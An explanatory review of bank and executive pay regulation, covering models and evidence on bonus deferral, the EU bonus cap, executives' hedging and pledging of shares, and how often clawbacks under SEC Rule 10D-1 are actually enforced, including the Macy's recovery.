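A ten-year rule makes both contracts much more expensive, and adds more to the cost of thorough care because more care requires a larger bonus and a larger bonus costs more to delay. Shareholders do best to pay a flat salary of $2 million and accept a careless manager. In the general model, too, care eventually falls towards zero as the compulsory wait grows. (The failure rates here are invented, so the example can't show whether a real rule of four or seven years is too long.)

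The effect is less predictable when the manager has poor outside offers. The bank then pays her more than she needs to stay, because only a large bonus motivates her to take care. To get more care, it can increase the bonus instead of deferring it for longer. For such a manager, even a slight extension of deferral can reduce care. In one family of examples, it does so if most of the evidence about her care comes early, but increases care if that evidence grows stronger over time.

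A single deferral rule may help with some employees and do harm with others. Traders can often move to hedge funds that the rule doesn't cover, but a traditional bank executive's best offers may come from other banks, and the same rule makes those offers less attractive too.

### Clawback of salaries

In this model, adding a clawback to the bonus changes nothing, because shareholders already make the bonus depend on the bank's survival. But they can reduce the bonus and pay more salary. If shareholders in the example still wanted only basic care under the three-year rule, they would offer a bonus worth $1.38 million and a salary of $1.12 million.

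Regulators could prevent this by making salaries subject to the same condition. The manager would have the whole $2.5 million at stake for three years. Being thorough would increase its expected value by about $405,000, slightly more than the $400,000 of extra effort, so she would be thorough even though shareholders had wanted her to be less so. Hoffmann and colleagues find that such a rule can achieve more than deferral alone if managers have good outside offers and the regulator knows how quickly evidence emerges. British regulators considered extending clawback to fixed pay. The rule would be harsh for an employee who needs her salary for living expenses, a problem the model leaves out because everyone in it is indifferent to risk.

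### Why capital rules come first

Capital rules require shareholders to fund more of the bank themselves, which gives them less reason to want managers who take risks. In the earlier subsidy example, raising the failure rate from 1% to 2% increased the subsidy by nearly $11 billion. If shareholders had to fund half of the investment, the increase would be about $6 billion, and if they funded all of it, there would be no subsidy. Shareholders who bear more of the losses can also set their managers' pay accordingly, and they probably know more than a regulator about what each manager does.

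In their summary for a Harvard law forum, Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend pay rules only where regulators cannot rely on capital rules. Even then, they favour moderate deferral for employees with lucrative outside offers.

An earlier model by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2015), gives a different reason why deferral might help. In the model, an employee both brings in business and checks its quality. A bank that badly wants new loans may pay commission at once, whether or not borrowers repay. If a rule forces the bank to defer the commission, it has little reason not to make the commission depend on repayment, which gives the employee more reason to check the borrower. Where a bank rewards new business less heavily, or has someone else do the checking, the same rule can make the checking less careful. This suggests that deferral may be more useful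 for people who sell loans than for those who approve them.

### How far to trust the model

von Thadden (2019), in *The economics of deferral and clawback requirements*, praised a draft of the main paper but objected that it leaves out the banker's choice between effort and risk. The manager earns her bonus because the bank is still in business. Real bonuses usually reward profit, which a banker can increase by working harder or by gambling. The published version replies that the tax argument still applies when managers choose both effort and risk. That is right as far as it goes, but working out which choices a rule would tax most then requires even more information.

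von Thadden also pointed out that the results depend on the manager's impatience, which she may know better than anyone else. If she were as patient as the bank, timing would play no part in the model. Hoffmann and colleagues answer that a dislike of risk would also make deferral costly, and they expect the same forces to apply.

Von Thadden asked whether this means that regulators should leave incentive pay alone. The model doesn't support that conclusion, because in some cases a moderate rule makes society better off. But a regulator would need to know a good deal about evidence, impatience and outside offers to tell whether a particular rule would do so, which makes the model more useful for showing that a longer wait can fail than for predicting whether it will.

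Another assumption of the model is that bank boards do what shareholders want. Bebchuk and Fried argue that executives can take risks that shareholders dislike. If they do, a deferral rule might benefit shareholders instead of acting as a tax on them.

### Experiments with malus and bonus caps

In *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (2018), Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, some of them at the Bank of England, tested bonus rules on volunteers in a laboratory. This let them change the pay scheme while keeping everything else the same. Some participants earned a bonus in proportion to their investment returns, with no penalty for losses. Others had a capped bonus or could lose bonus through malus. According to Central Banking's *BoE paper reports 'lab experiment' on banker bonuses*, participants on the proportional bonus took more risk than they would have with their own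 money. The cap and malus both reduced risk-taking.

In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019) found that the reduction in risk-taking shrank or disappeared when participants had to reach a high performance target to earn a bonus. This fits Tanaka and Thanassoulis's argument, because someone who earns nothing below the target has little to lose by gambling to reach it. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues also found some evidence that a cap made people search less hard for good projects. A banker who searches less carefully could end up with riskier loans.

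Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran a second experiment, with 253 participants, on bonuses that depend on beating one's peers. These bonuses led participants to take more risk and greatly weakened the effects of malus and the cap. Participants took less risk when they could receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. A bank that ranks its traders against one another might therefore undo part of the intended effect of malus.

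Malus can discourage risk-taking, at least when the target is modest and people are not competing. But the experiments tested the threat of losing a bonus more than the effect of waiting years for one, and the participants couldn't negotiate a higher salary or leave for a hedge fund.

### The British code of 2010

Britain first made bonus deferral compulsory in its Remuneration Code of 2010, which set a minimum of three years. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied the code's effect on systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one institution spreads through the financial system. They measured how much each company contributed to this risk and how exposed it was.

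Their 2016 working version, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016), covered 2,470 executives at 532 British companies from 2006 to 2012. It compared banks with the other companies before and after the code. Measures of systemic risk rose for both groups after 2010, but they rose less for the banks, as the regulators wanted.

Other companies are an imperfect comparison, however, because the crisis had hit banks harder and regulators were making banks hold more capital as well as changing their pay. De Angelis and colleagues point out that the improvement doesn't appear when Kleymenova and Tuna compare British banks with banks in the European Union or the United States.

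The code may still have worked, because the foreign banks were changing their pay too. The European Union adopted similar deferral rules in 2010, and large American banks were deferring much of their senior executives' pay without a binding rule. If deferral made all these banks safer, comparing them would show little difference. But stricter capital rules could have made them all safer even if deferral had no effect.

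Shares in the affected firms rose 5% in the three days around the code's announcement. If deferral only cost shareholders money, the shares should have fallen, so the rise favours the view that some bankers had been taking risks their shareholders disliked. But investors may instead have been relieved that the rules weren't stricter.

Chief executives became more likely to leave British banks for reasons other than dismissal, compared with those at other British companies. A new contract with a longer wait for pay may be worth less to an executive than a job elsewhere, although the unvested awards she would forfeit by leaving usually give her a reason to stay. The outside offers that help a moderate deferral rule work in Hoffmann and colleagues' model also make it easier for executives to leave.

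Cerasi and colleagues compared banks in countries that adopted the international pay standards with banks in countries that didn't. They found that chief executives' pay became more closely tied to risk where countries had adopted the standards, according to *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022). That is evidence of better incentives, which may or may not have led to safer decisions.

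### What happened to pay when Britain lengthened deferral

The evidence on how banks adjusted pay is clearer. In 2016, Britain raised the minimum deferral period from three years to seven for the most senior managers and from three to five for some other senior staff, leaving it at three for everyone else. Sakalauskaite and Harris used the Bank of England's confidential pay data to compare affected and unaffected employees at five large British banks from 2014 to 2017.

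After the change, the affected employees' total pay rose by about 3% more, or roughly £30,000 a year at their average pay. This looks like compensation for the longer wait, but the wait alone doesn't explain all of it. For someone moving from three equal yearly instalments to five, the average wait for deferred pay rises from two years to three. If half her pay is bonus and half of that is deferred, an extra year at 4% interest costs her about 1% of her pay. The rest of the increase could be compensation for the greater risk of malus, or be unrelated to deferral.

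The results for different groups raise some doubt about what caused the pay increase. It was nearly 4% for people whose minimum deferral period went to five years, but the main estimate showed no extra increase for those whose minimum went to seven. Sakalauskaite and Harris think this is partly because they trimmed extreme values from the data, which affected the highest earners most. They also could not tell which employees had been promoted. Still, affected employees' pay grew faster relative to the others' in 2016 than in the years before and after, so a permanent difference between the groups is a less likely explanation.

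Banks also reduced voluntary deferral, the share of the bonus deferred beyond the legal minimum. Among employees present in all four years, it fell from 4.7% to 2.2% for the affected group and from 4.5% to 3.5% for the others. For the most senior managers, the total share deferred fell from 70% to 64%.

This offset was small compared with the longer wait. If 70% of a manager's bonus had vested in equal instalments over three years, the average wait across her whole bonus was 1.4 years. With only 64% deferred, but vesting between the third and seventh years, the average wait was 3.2 years, more than twice as long.

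Banks also did not clearly replace bonuses with salaries. The affected employees' fixed pay rose slightly faster than other employees', but their bonuses did not shrink more relative to fixed pay than other employees' bonuses did. These results give little support to Hoffmann and colleagues' prediction of a shift to salary.

### The EU bonus cap

The shift to fixed pay was much clearer after the European Union capped bonuses in 2014. The cap limited a risk-taker's bonus to the amount of her fixed pay, or twice that amount if shareholders agreed. De Angelis and colleagues found that bonuses at British banks fell sharply relative to fixed pay, both for top executives and for other risk-takers. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner had already found that top executives' salaries rose after the cap.

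Sakalauskaite and Harris checked whether this continued, using 2014 to 2019 data on six British banks, most of which used the higher limit of 200% of fixed pay. They compared employees whose bonuses were between 175% and 200% of fixed pay with colleagues whose bonuses were between 100% and 175%. In the following year, those near the limit received about 5% more growth in fixed pay and no less growth in total pay. Banks raised fixed pay mainly through "role-based allowances", which count as fixed pay but which a bank can change when someone changes jobs. Only about 4% of employees in the sample were that close to the limit in any year, so the continuing cost to the banks was probably modest.

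The cap also worked against deferral. Suppose a banker earns £300,000 in fixed pay and a £1.2 million bonus, and the bank defers 60% of the bonus. It can withhold £720,000 if her decisions turn out badly. To keep her total pay at £1.5 million under the higher limit, the bank has to raise her fixed pay to £500,000 and cut her bonus to £1 million. If it still defers 60% of the bonus, it can withhold only £600,000.

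Colonnello and colleagues found that measures of EU banks' risk, including the cost of insuring against their default, rose relative to those of American banks after the bonus cap. But De Angelis and colleagues note that few EU banks outside Britain were close to the cap, and that the European debt crisis and new American rules were affecting the two groups differently.

After Britain removed the bonus cap in October 2023, De Angelis and colleagues compared British banks with EU banks, which still had it. Top managers' variable pay rose by about 32% relative to the EU banks', their fixed pay fell by 15%, and their total pay rose by 19%. Banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 moved back towards them most strongly, so ten years of the cap had not changed their preferences much.

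The researchers found little evidence that the risk of extreme losses rose. British banks did borrow more, and their share prices became more sensitive to the overall stock market, by 15% to 22% of the average. Larger bonuses might encourage executives to take market risk because they can offset it with their own trades. But larger bonuses also leave more pay to defer, so the study measures the combined effect of stronger rewards for success and more money at stake if things go wrong.

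### Why the effect of deferral is hard to isolate

Each change to the deferral rules came at almost the same time as changes to other rules. Regulators were rewriting bank capital rules when the 2010 code came in. In 2016 Britain also made senior managers personally accountable for particular parts of their banks and strengthened malus and clawback. A manager who became more cautious that year may have been more worried about action by the regulator than about losing a bonus in 2023.

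Pay is easier to study than risk because it can be measured for each employee. Sakalauskaite and Harris could compare the pay of two people at the same bank, only one of whom had a longer deferral period. But both people contributed to the bank's risk, so researchers studying risk have to compare whole banks, and there are few large ones.

Bank failures are also too rare to show whether deferral rules reduce risk. If six banks each had a 1% chance of failing every year, the expected number of failures over ten years would be 0.6. A deferral rule that halved the risk would reduce that to 0.3, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers therefore rely on share prices and the cost of default insurance, but if investors expect a government to rescue a bank's creditors, that insurance can stay cheap while the bank takes more risk.

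Britain's cut in deferral in October 2025 gives researchers another chance to study the question. But Britain had removed its bonus cap only two years earlier, and banks were still moving pay from salaries to bonuses, so the effects of the two changes will be difficult to separate.

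## How executives can undo deferred incentives by hedging and pledging

A deferred share gives an executive a reason to care about the future only if she loses money when its price falls. Hedging shifts some of that loss to a bank while she keeps the share, its dividends and its voting rights. When she pledges shares, she borrows money against them and normally keeps the risk.

An executive who wants less risk can sell her shares once they have vested and any retention period is over. CFA Institute's *The Ethics of Hedging by Executives* (2013) lists reasons to hedge instead. Hedging puts off capital gains tax, avoids alarming investors and gets round restrictions on selling. It threatens deferred pay because those restrictions are meant to keep executives exposed to the share price.

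### A collar on 100,000 shares

Suppose an executive owns 100,000 vested shares at $100 each but may not sell them for three years. She buys a put option from a bank, which gives her the right to sell the shares at $90, and sells the bank a call option, which gives it the right to buy them at $115. If the two options are worth the same, she pays nothing upfront, and bankers call the arrangement a zero-cost collar.

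| Share price after three years | Her gain or loss without the collar | With the collar |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$5 million | −$1 million |
| $90 | −$1 million | −$1 million |
| $105 | +$500,000 | +$500,000 |
| $140 | +$4 million | +$1.5 million |

The collar has no effect if the final share price is between $90 and $115. If she cuts useful research and the final price is $102 instead of $105, she still loses the full $300,000. But if a bad acquisition lowers the final price from $80 to $50, she loses nothing more. A collar therefore weakens deferral most when it is meant to discourage disasters, as at banks.

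Real collars often let the executive keep more of the gains. In *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments*, a 2009 draft based on American filings, Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy report that the median collar had a floor 10% below the starting price and a ceiling 41% above it, and lasted about three years.

### Swaps, prepaid forwards and exchange funds

In 1994 Lorne Weil, chief executive of the American company Autotote, agreed to swap the return on 500,000 of his shares, worth $13.4 million, for interest payments from Bankers Trust. The swap removed all his price risk on those shares, because the bank took any gain and bore any loss. The price then fell 20%. A 1997 tax law treated such swaps as sales, so most executives turned to other contracts.

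One way to hedge is a prepaid variable forward, in which an executive receives cash now and delivers shares later. The bank usually pays 80% to 90% of the shares' value upfront. Suppose it pays an executive $8.5 million for her promise to deliver up to 100,000 shares in three years, when she will be free to sell them. The contract has a floor of $100 and a ceiling of $130.

If the price falls to $50, she hands over all the shares and keeps the $8.5 million. If it rises to $125, she hands over only $10 million worth, or 80,000 shares, and keeps the rest. In a simple version of the contract, the bank also takes any gain above $130, so at $150 she hands over shares worth $12 million and keeps $3 million worth.

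An exchange fund spreads the risk instead of selling it to a bank. Executives from different companies put their shares into one partnership, and each owns a slice of the whole. With 50 equal contributors, only about 2% of an executive's slice depends on her own company. If that company's shares halved, she would lose about $10,000 on a $1 million contribution, compared with $500,000 if she had kept the shares. Members must usually stay for up to seven years, and the fund must keep at least a fifth of its money in assets such as property to preserve the tax advantage.

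### Shares that have not vested

An executive usually can't transfer unvested shares, so she can't put them into an exchange fund or pledge them to a bank. She could still buy put options that pay out in cash. A hedge on the share price doesn't protect her from malus itself, though, and it stays in force if she forfeits the award. Suppose she holds puts at $90 on 100,000 unvested shares, and the company cancels the award because she hid a safety problem. If the scandal takes the price to $50, her puts pay $4 million. If she had sold calls at $115 and the price rose to $140 after she forfeited the shares, she would owe the bank $2.5 million with no shares to cover it.

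An executive can offset a new award more simply by selling or hedging shares she already owns. In *Trading Away Incentives*, Colonnello, Curatola and Xia (2022) studied top executives at American public companies from 1992 to 2020. When executives received restricted shares, they sold a comparable amount of unrestricted stock, though they did little to offset new options. In the average chief executive's eighth year, sales reduced her ownership by about 11%, or $14.4 million.

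These sales don't completely undo deferral. If an executive with 100,000 free shares receives 50,000 locked ones and sells 50,000 free ones, she still has 100,000 shares at stake, but half of them are now locked. The board has not increased her stake, but it has made her wait longer to sell half of it. She still has the usual reason to push up the price before she sells her free shares.

An executive might also bet against related shares. The head of an oil company could buy a fund that rises when oil company shares fall. That would protect her if the oil price collapsed, but not if she managed her company worse than its rivals.

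### When hedging is harmless

An executive can't control the stock market, so she learns nothing about her own decisions from losing money when it falls. If she hedges only that risk, she still loses money when she makes mistakes, and she may demand less extra pay for holding locked shares. *CEO compensation, diversification, and incentives* (Jin, 2002) shows in a model that if a chief executive can trade the market herself, her company's exposure to the market doesn't affect how strong her incentives should be.

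Acharya and Bisin (2009), in *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value*, note that an executive can also choose which kind of risk her company takes. A drug company can try to invent a new drug, where most of the risk of failure is specific to the company, or it can try to sell more of its existing drugs, where sales depend more on demand across the economy. If the executive can hedge only market risk, she has a reason to prefer the existing drugs.

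The company's total risk combines the two kinds:

total variance = (market risk)² + (company-specific risk)²

Suppose both projects have a total standard deviation of 30%. For the new drug, market risk is 10% and company-specific risk is about 28%. For the existing drugs, the figures are 25% and about 17%. After she hedges the market risk, a typical swing in $10 million of her shares is $2.8 million with the new drug and $1.7 million with the existing ones. She may therefore reject the new drug even if it is worth more. Shareholders would rather bear company-specific risk than market risk, because spreading their money across many investments reduces only the company-specific part.

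Acharya and Bisin conclude that executives should own less of companies that are naturally more exposed to the market. *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value* offers some support for their mechanism, with evidence that stock options may not encourage company-specific projects when managers can choose projects with market risk instead. This is also a problem for long time horizons, because much of the research that takes a decade to pay off is specific to one company.

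Hedging the company's own risk is more dangerous. Acharya and Bisin note that without restrictions, managers could completely undo their incentives. A board that expects some hedging can grant more shares. If it wants an executive to bear the risk of 100,000 shares and thinks she will hedge a third of what she receives, it can give her 150,000. Gao (2010), in *Optimal compensation contracts when managers can hedge*, found that boards tie pay more closely to performance where hedging is cheap.

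Gao also found that executives who could hedge cheaply were less inclined to diversify their companies into other businesses. This may benefit shareholders, because an executive who can protect her own wealth by hedging has less reason to reduce the company's risk at their expense.

Boards may also rely less on the share price when setting pay. *CEO Hedging Opportunities and the Weighting of Performance Measures in Compensation Contracts* reports that boards give accounting measures more weight where chief executives can hedge. Chief executives can't easily hedge their company's profit, but rewarding them for this year's profit is likely to make them short-sighted.

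### How much insiders hedge

*Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon, 2001) examined 85 collars and a few swaps from 65 companies between 1996 and 1998. The hedges reduced the effective ownership of insiders (executives, directors and large shareholders) by about 25% on average.

The 2009 draft covers a much larger sample of 2,010 hedges by 1,181 insiders at 911 companies from 1996 to 2006. The table shows share returns relative to those of companies of similar size in the same industry.

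| Contract | Part of the insider's holding hedged | Return in the year before | Return in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Prepaid forward | 28% | +17% | −8% |
| Exchange fund | 9% | +37% | +11% |

Hedging after a large rise makes sense for anyone with too much money in one company. The share price falls that followed collars and forwards are more suspicious. The price ended below the collar's floor in 58% of cases, compared with 39% for similar companies given the same hypothetical floor. Companies whose insiders used collars or forwards also had more shareholder lawsuits and restatements afterwards.

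Insiders can also exploit bad news through ordinary sales. When Bettis and colleagues compared collars with similarly large sales by insiders at other companies, the shortfall shrank from 22% to 8%, which suggests that much of it was not specific to collars. The smaller 2001 study had found no significant fall. In the published version, *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?* (2015), Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy still conclude that the evidence on collars and forwards fits strategic timing better, while insiders seem to use exchange funds mainly to diversify.

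Jagolinzer, Matsunaga and Yeung (2007) studied 203 forwards at 100 companies in *An Analysis of Insiders' Use of Prepaid Variable Forward Transactions*. The average contract covered $22 million of shares, or 30% of the insider's wealth in the company, and profits and share prices fell afterwards. If insiders expected the decline, the forwards let them avoid losses that deferral was supposed to make them bear.

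A hedge can also defeat a holding period after retirement. Maurice Greenberg stepped down as chief executive of the insurer AIG in 2005, and that November he hedged 4.42 million shares, then trading at around $67. According to the 2009 draft, he handed the shares over in 2008, when they were worth $1.97 each, and came out more than $230 million ahead. The draft offers this as a possible case of opportunism. It is hard to believe that anyone in 2005 foresaw AIG's collapse three years later, but the hedge would have protected Greenberg whether or not he did.

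Researchers may have missed many hedges. For 1996 to 2002, Jagolinzer and colleagues found 74 prepaid forwards by searching electronic filings, while Bettis and colleagues found 444 because a data company had also read paper filings. Even so, 2,010 hedges in 11 years is fewer than 200 a year across thousands of companies. Colonnello and colleagues cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found no such hedges by chief executives at 98 large American financial firms at the start of the 2008 crisis. Hidden hedging therefore probably doesn't explain why those executives' large shareholdings did not make their banks safer.

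### Borrowing against shares

Now suppose the executive borrows $6 million against her 100,000 shares at $100 and spends it on a house. She no longer has to wait for the money, but she still gains or loses $100,000 for every dollar the share price moves. If she must repay the loan whatever happens, a fall to $30 costs her $7 million, the same as before.

If the lender can claim only the shares, however, she can hand them over at $30, when they are worth $3 million, keep the $6 million and lose only $4 million. Ignoring interest, this kind of loan works like a put option with a strike price of $60.

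Pledging can make a long retention period more bearable without removing much of its incentive. An executive who wants extra pay for having to hold shares for ten years might accept less if she can borrow against them. But the lender will have a claim on those shares, which could make a later clawback harder.

The larger danger is a margin call, in which the lender demands more security because the share price has fallen. Fabisik (2019), in *Why do U.S. CEOs pledge their own company's stock?*, describes an estimate in which the lender advances 60% of the shares' value and requires the shares to stay worth at least 120% of the loan. On those terms, an executive who pledges $10 million of shares can borrow $6 million, and faces a margin call if the shares fall by more than 28%, to below $7.2 million.

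At $65, the executive could satisfy the lender by repaying about $583,000 in cash. If she has no cash, she has to sell $3.5 million of shares, about 54,000 of her 100,000, to reduce the loan enough. An executive who planned to hold her shares for ten years can therefore have to sell more than half of them within a week. In Stein's model, the prospect of such a sale raises w, the fraction of her stake whose value depends on today's price. She may cut research to raise profit, or do something more harmful to the company.

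Zhang (2024), in *Share pledging is linked to higher corporate misconduct in China, study finds*, attributes the accounting fraud at WorldCom largely to chief executive Bernard Ebbers's attempts to avoid margin calls. Shen and Zhang (2025), in *Share Pledging of Insiders and Corporate Debt Contracting*, argue that an insider's loan backed by pledged shares can raise the company's own borrowing costs. One reason, according to Macquarie University's summary of that research, *Invited to post on Oxford Business Law Blog*, is that insiders who fear a margin call have a strong incentive to keep the share price up.

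Rising interest rates also put pressure on borrowers, because most of these loans have floating rates. Fortune (2024) reported that the main American benchmark rate had risen from almost zero to more than 5% since September 2021, which increased borrowers' monthly payments even if their shares had held their value.

### Evidence from America and Taiwan

Fabisik found that 7.6% of listed American companies had a chief executive who pledged shares at some point between 2007 and 2016. These executives pledged 38% of their shares on average. The median loan was $4.9 million, but a few very large loans brought the average to $65 million. In 90.5% of cases, executives wanted to raise cash without selling their shares. In 6%, they used the loan to buy more of the company's shares, and in 3.5%, they pledged shares as part of a hedge.

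Companies with pledging chief executives did not noticeably change their research, investment or diversification when their industries did badly. But heavy pledging seemed to worsen price falls in 2008. Between the end of May and the end of October, each extra 13.9 percentage points of a chief executive's shares pledged was associated with returns 2.9 percentage points lower. That year the co-founder of Chesapeake Energy had to sell $569 million of shares to meet margin calls, and the share price dropped 40%.

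Fabisik also looked at how investors reacted when the shareholder adviser ISS changed its policy on pledging. In October 2012 ISS proposed to oppose all pledging, and share prices fell 0.1% to 0.4% relative to others at companies whose chief executives had pledged shares. A month later ISS limited its opposition to significant pledging, and share prices rose 0.5% to 1% at companies whose chief executives had pledged more than 1% of the company. Investors apparently preferred a small pledge to a sale but disliked a large one, although movements this small over a few days could have other causes.

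The harm looks greater in Taiwan, where about half of listed companies had insiders with pledged shares. In *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock as Collateral*, Dou, Masulis and Zein (2019) studied a 2011 law that removed voting rights from any pledged shares beyond half of an insider's holding. At companies where insiders risked losing control, the pledged portion of their holdings fell by 24 percentage points by the end of 2012. These companies' market value relative to their assets rose by up to 9.6% compared with similar companies.

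The timing of the law makes this better evidence than a simple comparison of companies with and without pledging. However, the law also threatened controlling shareholders' power, and investors may have welcomed that for its own sake. Dou and colleagues found that pledging was associated with less research and capital spending and more diversification, but mainly where a controlling shareholder had pledged shares. These shareholders could lose control of the company in a margin call, so they have an unusually strong reason to avoid risk.

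During the 2008 crisis, the most exposed Taiwanese companies lost 21.6 percentage points more than similar companies without pledging. Dou and colleagues chose this group partly because insiders' holdings had fallen, but some insiders may have sold because they knew of trouble rather than because a lender forced them to. Pan and Qian (2024), in *Firm financing through insider stock pledges*, suggest that local market conditions may explain the harm found in America and Taiwan.

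### Bans, disclosure and how to check

American law bars insiders from selling their own company's shares short (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less), but it does not generally ban collars or pledging. Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to make companies disclose whether they let employees and directors hedge. Under the rule the SEC adopted in 2018, companies may allow hedging as long as they disclose it.

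Insiders must report their own hedges within two business days. The SEC has required companies to disclose pledges since 2006, but these disclosures usually appear only once a year. Fabisik points out that an executive might avoid disclosure by repaying the loan shortly before the reporting date. Both duties remain in force in 2026. The SEC's November proposal would amend Item 403, which contains the pledging disclosure, but does not list Item 407, which covers hedging policies.

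Banks face stricter rules. EU and British rules implement the 2009 international standards by requiring staff to promise not to use personal hedging or insurance to protect their deferred pay. European Banking Authority guidelines add spot checks on accounts that staff hold at the bank. Accounts held elsewhere are harder to check, especially a spouse's.

Companies outside banking have also become stricter. In *Survey Results*, a 2009 poll by TheCorporateCounsel.net, 37% of 90 respondents said their insider trading policies prohibited hedging, and 23% said they prohibited pledging. In a small random sample of companies for 2019, Colonnello and colleagues found that the great majority banned hedging by executives. ISS has helped enforce limits on pledging. According to Dou and colleagues, pledging was the fifth most common reason ISS advised voting against a director in the 2016 season of shareholder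 meetings.

A ban works only if someone can detect a breach. Bisin, Gottardi and Rampini (2008), in *Managerial Hedging and Portfolio Monitoring*, assume that checking an executive's investments is possible but expensive, and that shareholders who find a hedge can seize only what it pays. Under these assumptions, shareholders should check only when the company does badly. In the collar example, a check when the share price is $50 could recover $4 million, while one at $105 would recover nothing.

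In their model, the board also pays the executive less in a bad year if it checks her investments than if it doesn't, even when it finds no hedge. The higher pay in unchecked bad years makes her less inclined to hedge. A real executive might reasonably object to losing pay over an inspection that cleared her. A pay committee could still follow the advice on timing by asking for her brokerage statements when it meets after a bad year to consider malus.

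## Whether revocable pay is in fact revoked

A pay committee that discovers a forbidden hedge or a hidden loss still has to decide whether to act on it. Malus and clawbacks influence an executive only if she expects to lose her pay when she deserves to and to keep it otherwise, and companies find both hard to ensure.

### Sparing the guilty and penalising the innocent

A board may let a colleague keep pay that it should revoke. By the time it decides, the harm has been done, and recovering her pay won't undo it. The directors face a quarrel, perhaps a lawsuit, and publicity about decisions they may have approved themselves, while any money they recover goes to shareholders. Leniency is easier in each case, even though executives who expect it will behave worse.

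A company may also cancel pay that an executive has fairly earned. Once she has done the work, the company saves every dollar it cancels. A new owner, or a company short of cash, may therefore look for reasons to cancel her pay.

Economists call these commitment problems, because the payer wants to promise one thing beforehand and has a reason to do another afterwards. Both weaken the same incentive:

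cost of misconduct = award × (chance of losing it after misconduct − chance of losing it after good conduct)

Suppose an executive has a deferred award of $1 million, and misconduct comes to light 80% of the time. If the board cancels the award whenever it discovers misconduct, and only then, misconduct costs her $800,000 on average. If it cancels the award in only half of those cases, the average cost falls to $400,000. Now suppose the company also cancels a fifth of all the remaining awards to save money. She expects to lose $520,000 if she misbehaves and $200,000 if she doesn't, so misconduct costs her only $320,000. The company would also have to promise her $1.25 million for her to expect $1 million if she behaves well.

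Giving the board more discretion makes unfair cancellation easier, because a vague ground such as "damage to reputation" can cover almost anything. Remesal suggests that some obstacles to clawbacks may exist to protect managers from mistaken or opportunistic recovery. A fixed rule protects managers better but misses cases that nobody foresaw. For example, Rule 10D-1 applies only after a restatement, so it would not have reached the chief executives of Wells Fargo or McDonald's, whose misconduct cases did not involve restated accounts.

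### The record under Rule 10D-1

The best evidence on how often companies recover pay comes from the reports that American companies must file after correcting their accounts. Olga Usvyatsky, who tracks these filings, published the yearly counts below in National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026). The figures for early 2026 are also hers, as reported in Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026).

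| Companies reporting | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected error | 289 | 235 | 142 |
| A check for excess pay | 53 | 90 | 57 |
| A clawback | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Most companies file their annual reports in the first half of the year, so the 2026 figures will probably not double by the end of the year. Six companies reported clawbacks in the first half of 2025.

Mark Borges of the pay consultancy Compensia counted somewhat more. By August 2026, 118 companies had reported the results of their checks, and 19 of them had found pay to recover (survey summarised in Ervine, 2026, *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks*). Borges included the statements that companies send shareholders before annual meetings, which may explain the difference.

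The 19 companies had recovered $9.8 million so far, little more than half of what the median S&P 500 chief executive earned in 2025. Individual recoveries ranged from $2,900 to $3.8 million, with a median of $193,000. Some companies had not yet determined whether they had to recover anything. The data centre operator Core Scientific told shareholders in 2026 that it was still working this out, according to Ervine (2026).

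### Deterrence or weakness

A low number of recoveries could mean that executives are keeping the accounts accurate or that companies are avoiding the duty to collect. The fall in corrected errors is consistent with deterrence, as is Leeds School of Business's report that newly covered companies hired extra accountants. But the number of corrected errors in 2024 was probably inflated, because the SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers that May and new auditors then found errors in its clients' accounts. The number would also fall if executives resisted admitting errors.

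The number of missing checks looks more like a weakness. In 2025, 145 of the 235 companies that corrected an error did not report checking for excess pay. Some corrections don't require a check, but Ervine was surprised to see the same gap in 2026 because those cases are fairly limited.

Many companies that did check had an innocent reason to recover nothing. An error in delivery costs doesn't affect a bonus based on sales, and executives at a company that missed its profit target may have earned no bonus. The rule also exempts pay received before 2 October 2023, so a company whose financial year is the calendar year could not face a full three-year look-back until 2026.

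To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many executives *should* have lost pay. Restatements give a rough idea of that number for accounting errors. Malus at banks is harder to judge. EU and British rules require banks to disclose how much deferred pay they cut each year, but those totals leave out cases where a committee considered a cut but did not make one.

### Macy's

In late 2024 the department store chain Macy's discovered that one employee had hidden about $151 million of delivery costs over three years by falsifying entries and documents. The company judged the errors immaterial to any past period, so it made a "little r" correction.

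According to Macy's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the false entries raised the profit measure used for 2023 bonuses by $81 million. The profit part of the bonus should have paid out at 51.59% of target instead of 60.47%. Executives together received $4,151,272 for that part but were due $3,541,659, so they owed the company $609,613.

The executives' performance shares required more judgement, because half of each award depended on how Macy's shares had performed against those of other retailers. An advisory firm estimated what the share price would have been with accurate accounts. The payout would have changed only if the errors had inflated the price by 17.8%. One calculation, based on diluted earnings per share, pointed to a smaller payout, but the firm set it aside, partly because the price had fallen much less than that calculation implied when the errors became public. The pay committee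 did not take back any of these shares. That seems reasonable, since the hidden costs totalled about 3.5% of the company's market value, but the case shows that a fixed rule can still leave much room for judgement.

Macy's executives still owed the company $352,093 on 1 April 2025. Macy's (2026) later reported recovering $114,703 from its chief executive, Tony Spring, $75,480 from its head of human resources and $108,968 from its former finance chief, Adrian Mitchell. Macy's blamed the false entries on one employee, so these executives were repaying money because of someone else's misconduct. The analyst David Swartz told Retail Dive that the recovery "isn't exactly a penalty".

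Mitchell left in June 2025 with $1.9 million in severance and another $2.7 million to settle claims about long-term pay and other matters. Rule 10D-1 would forbid Macy's to reimburse Mitchell for the clawback, and the settlement had other stated grounds. But the settlement was about 25 times what Mitchell had repaid, so shareholders would struggle to spot a reimbursement within it.

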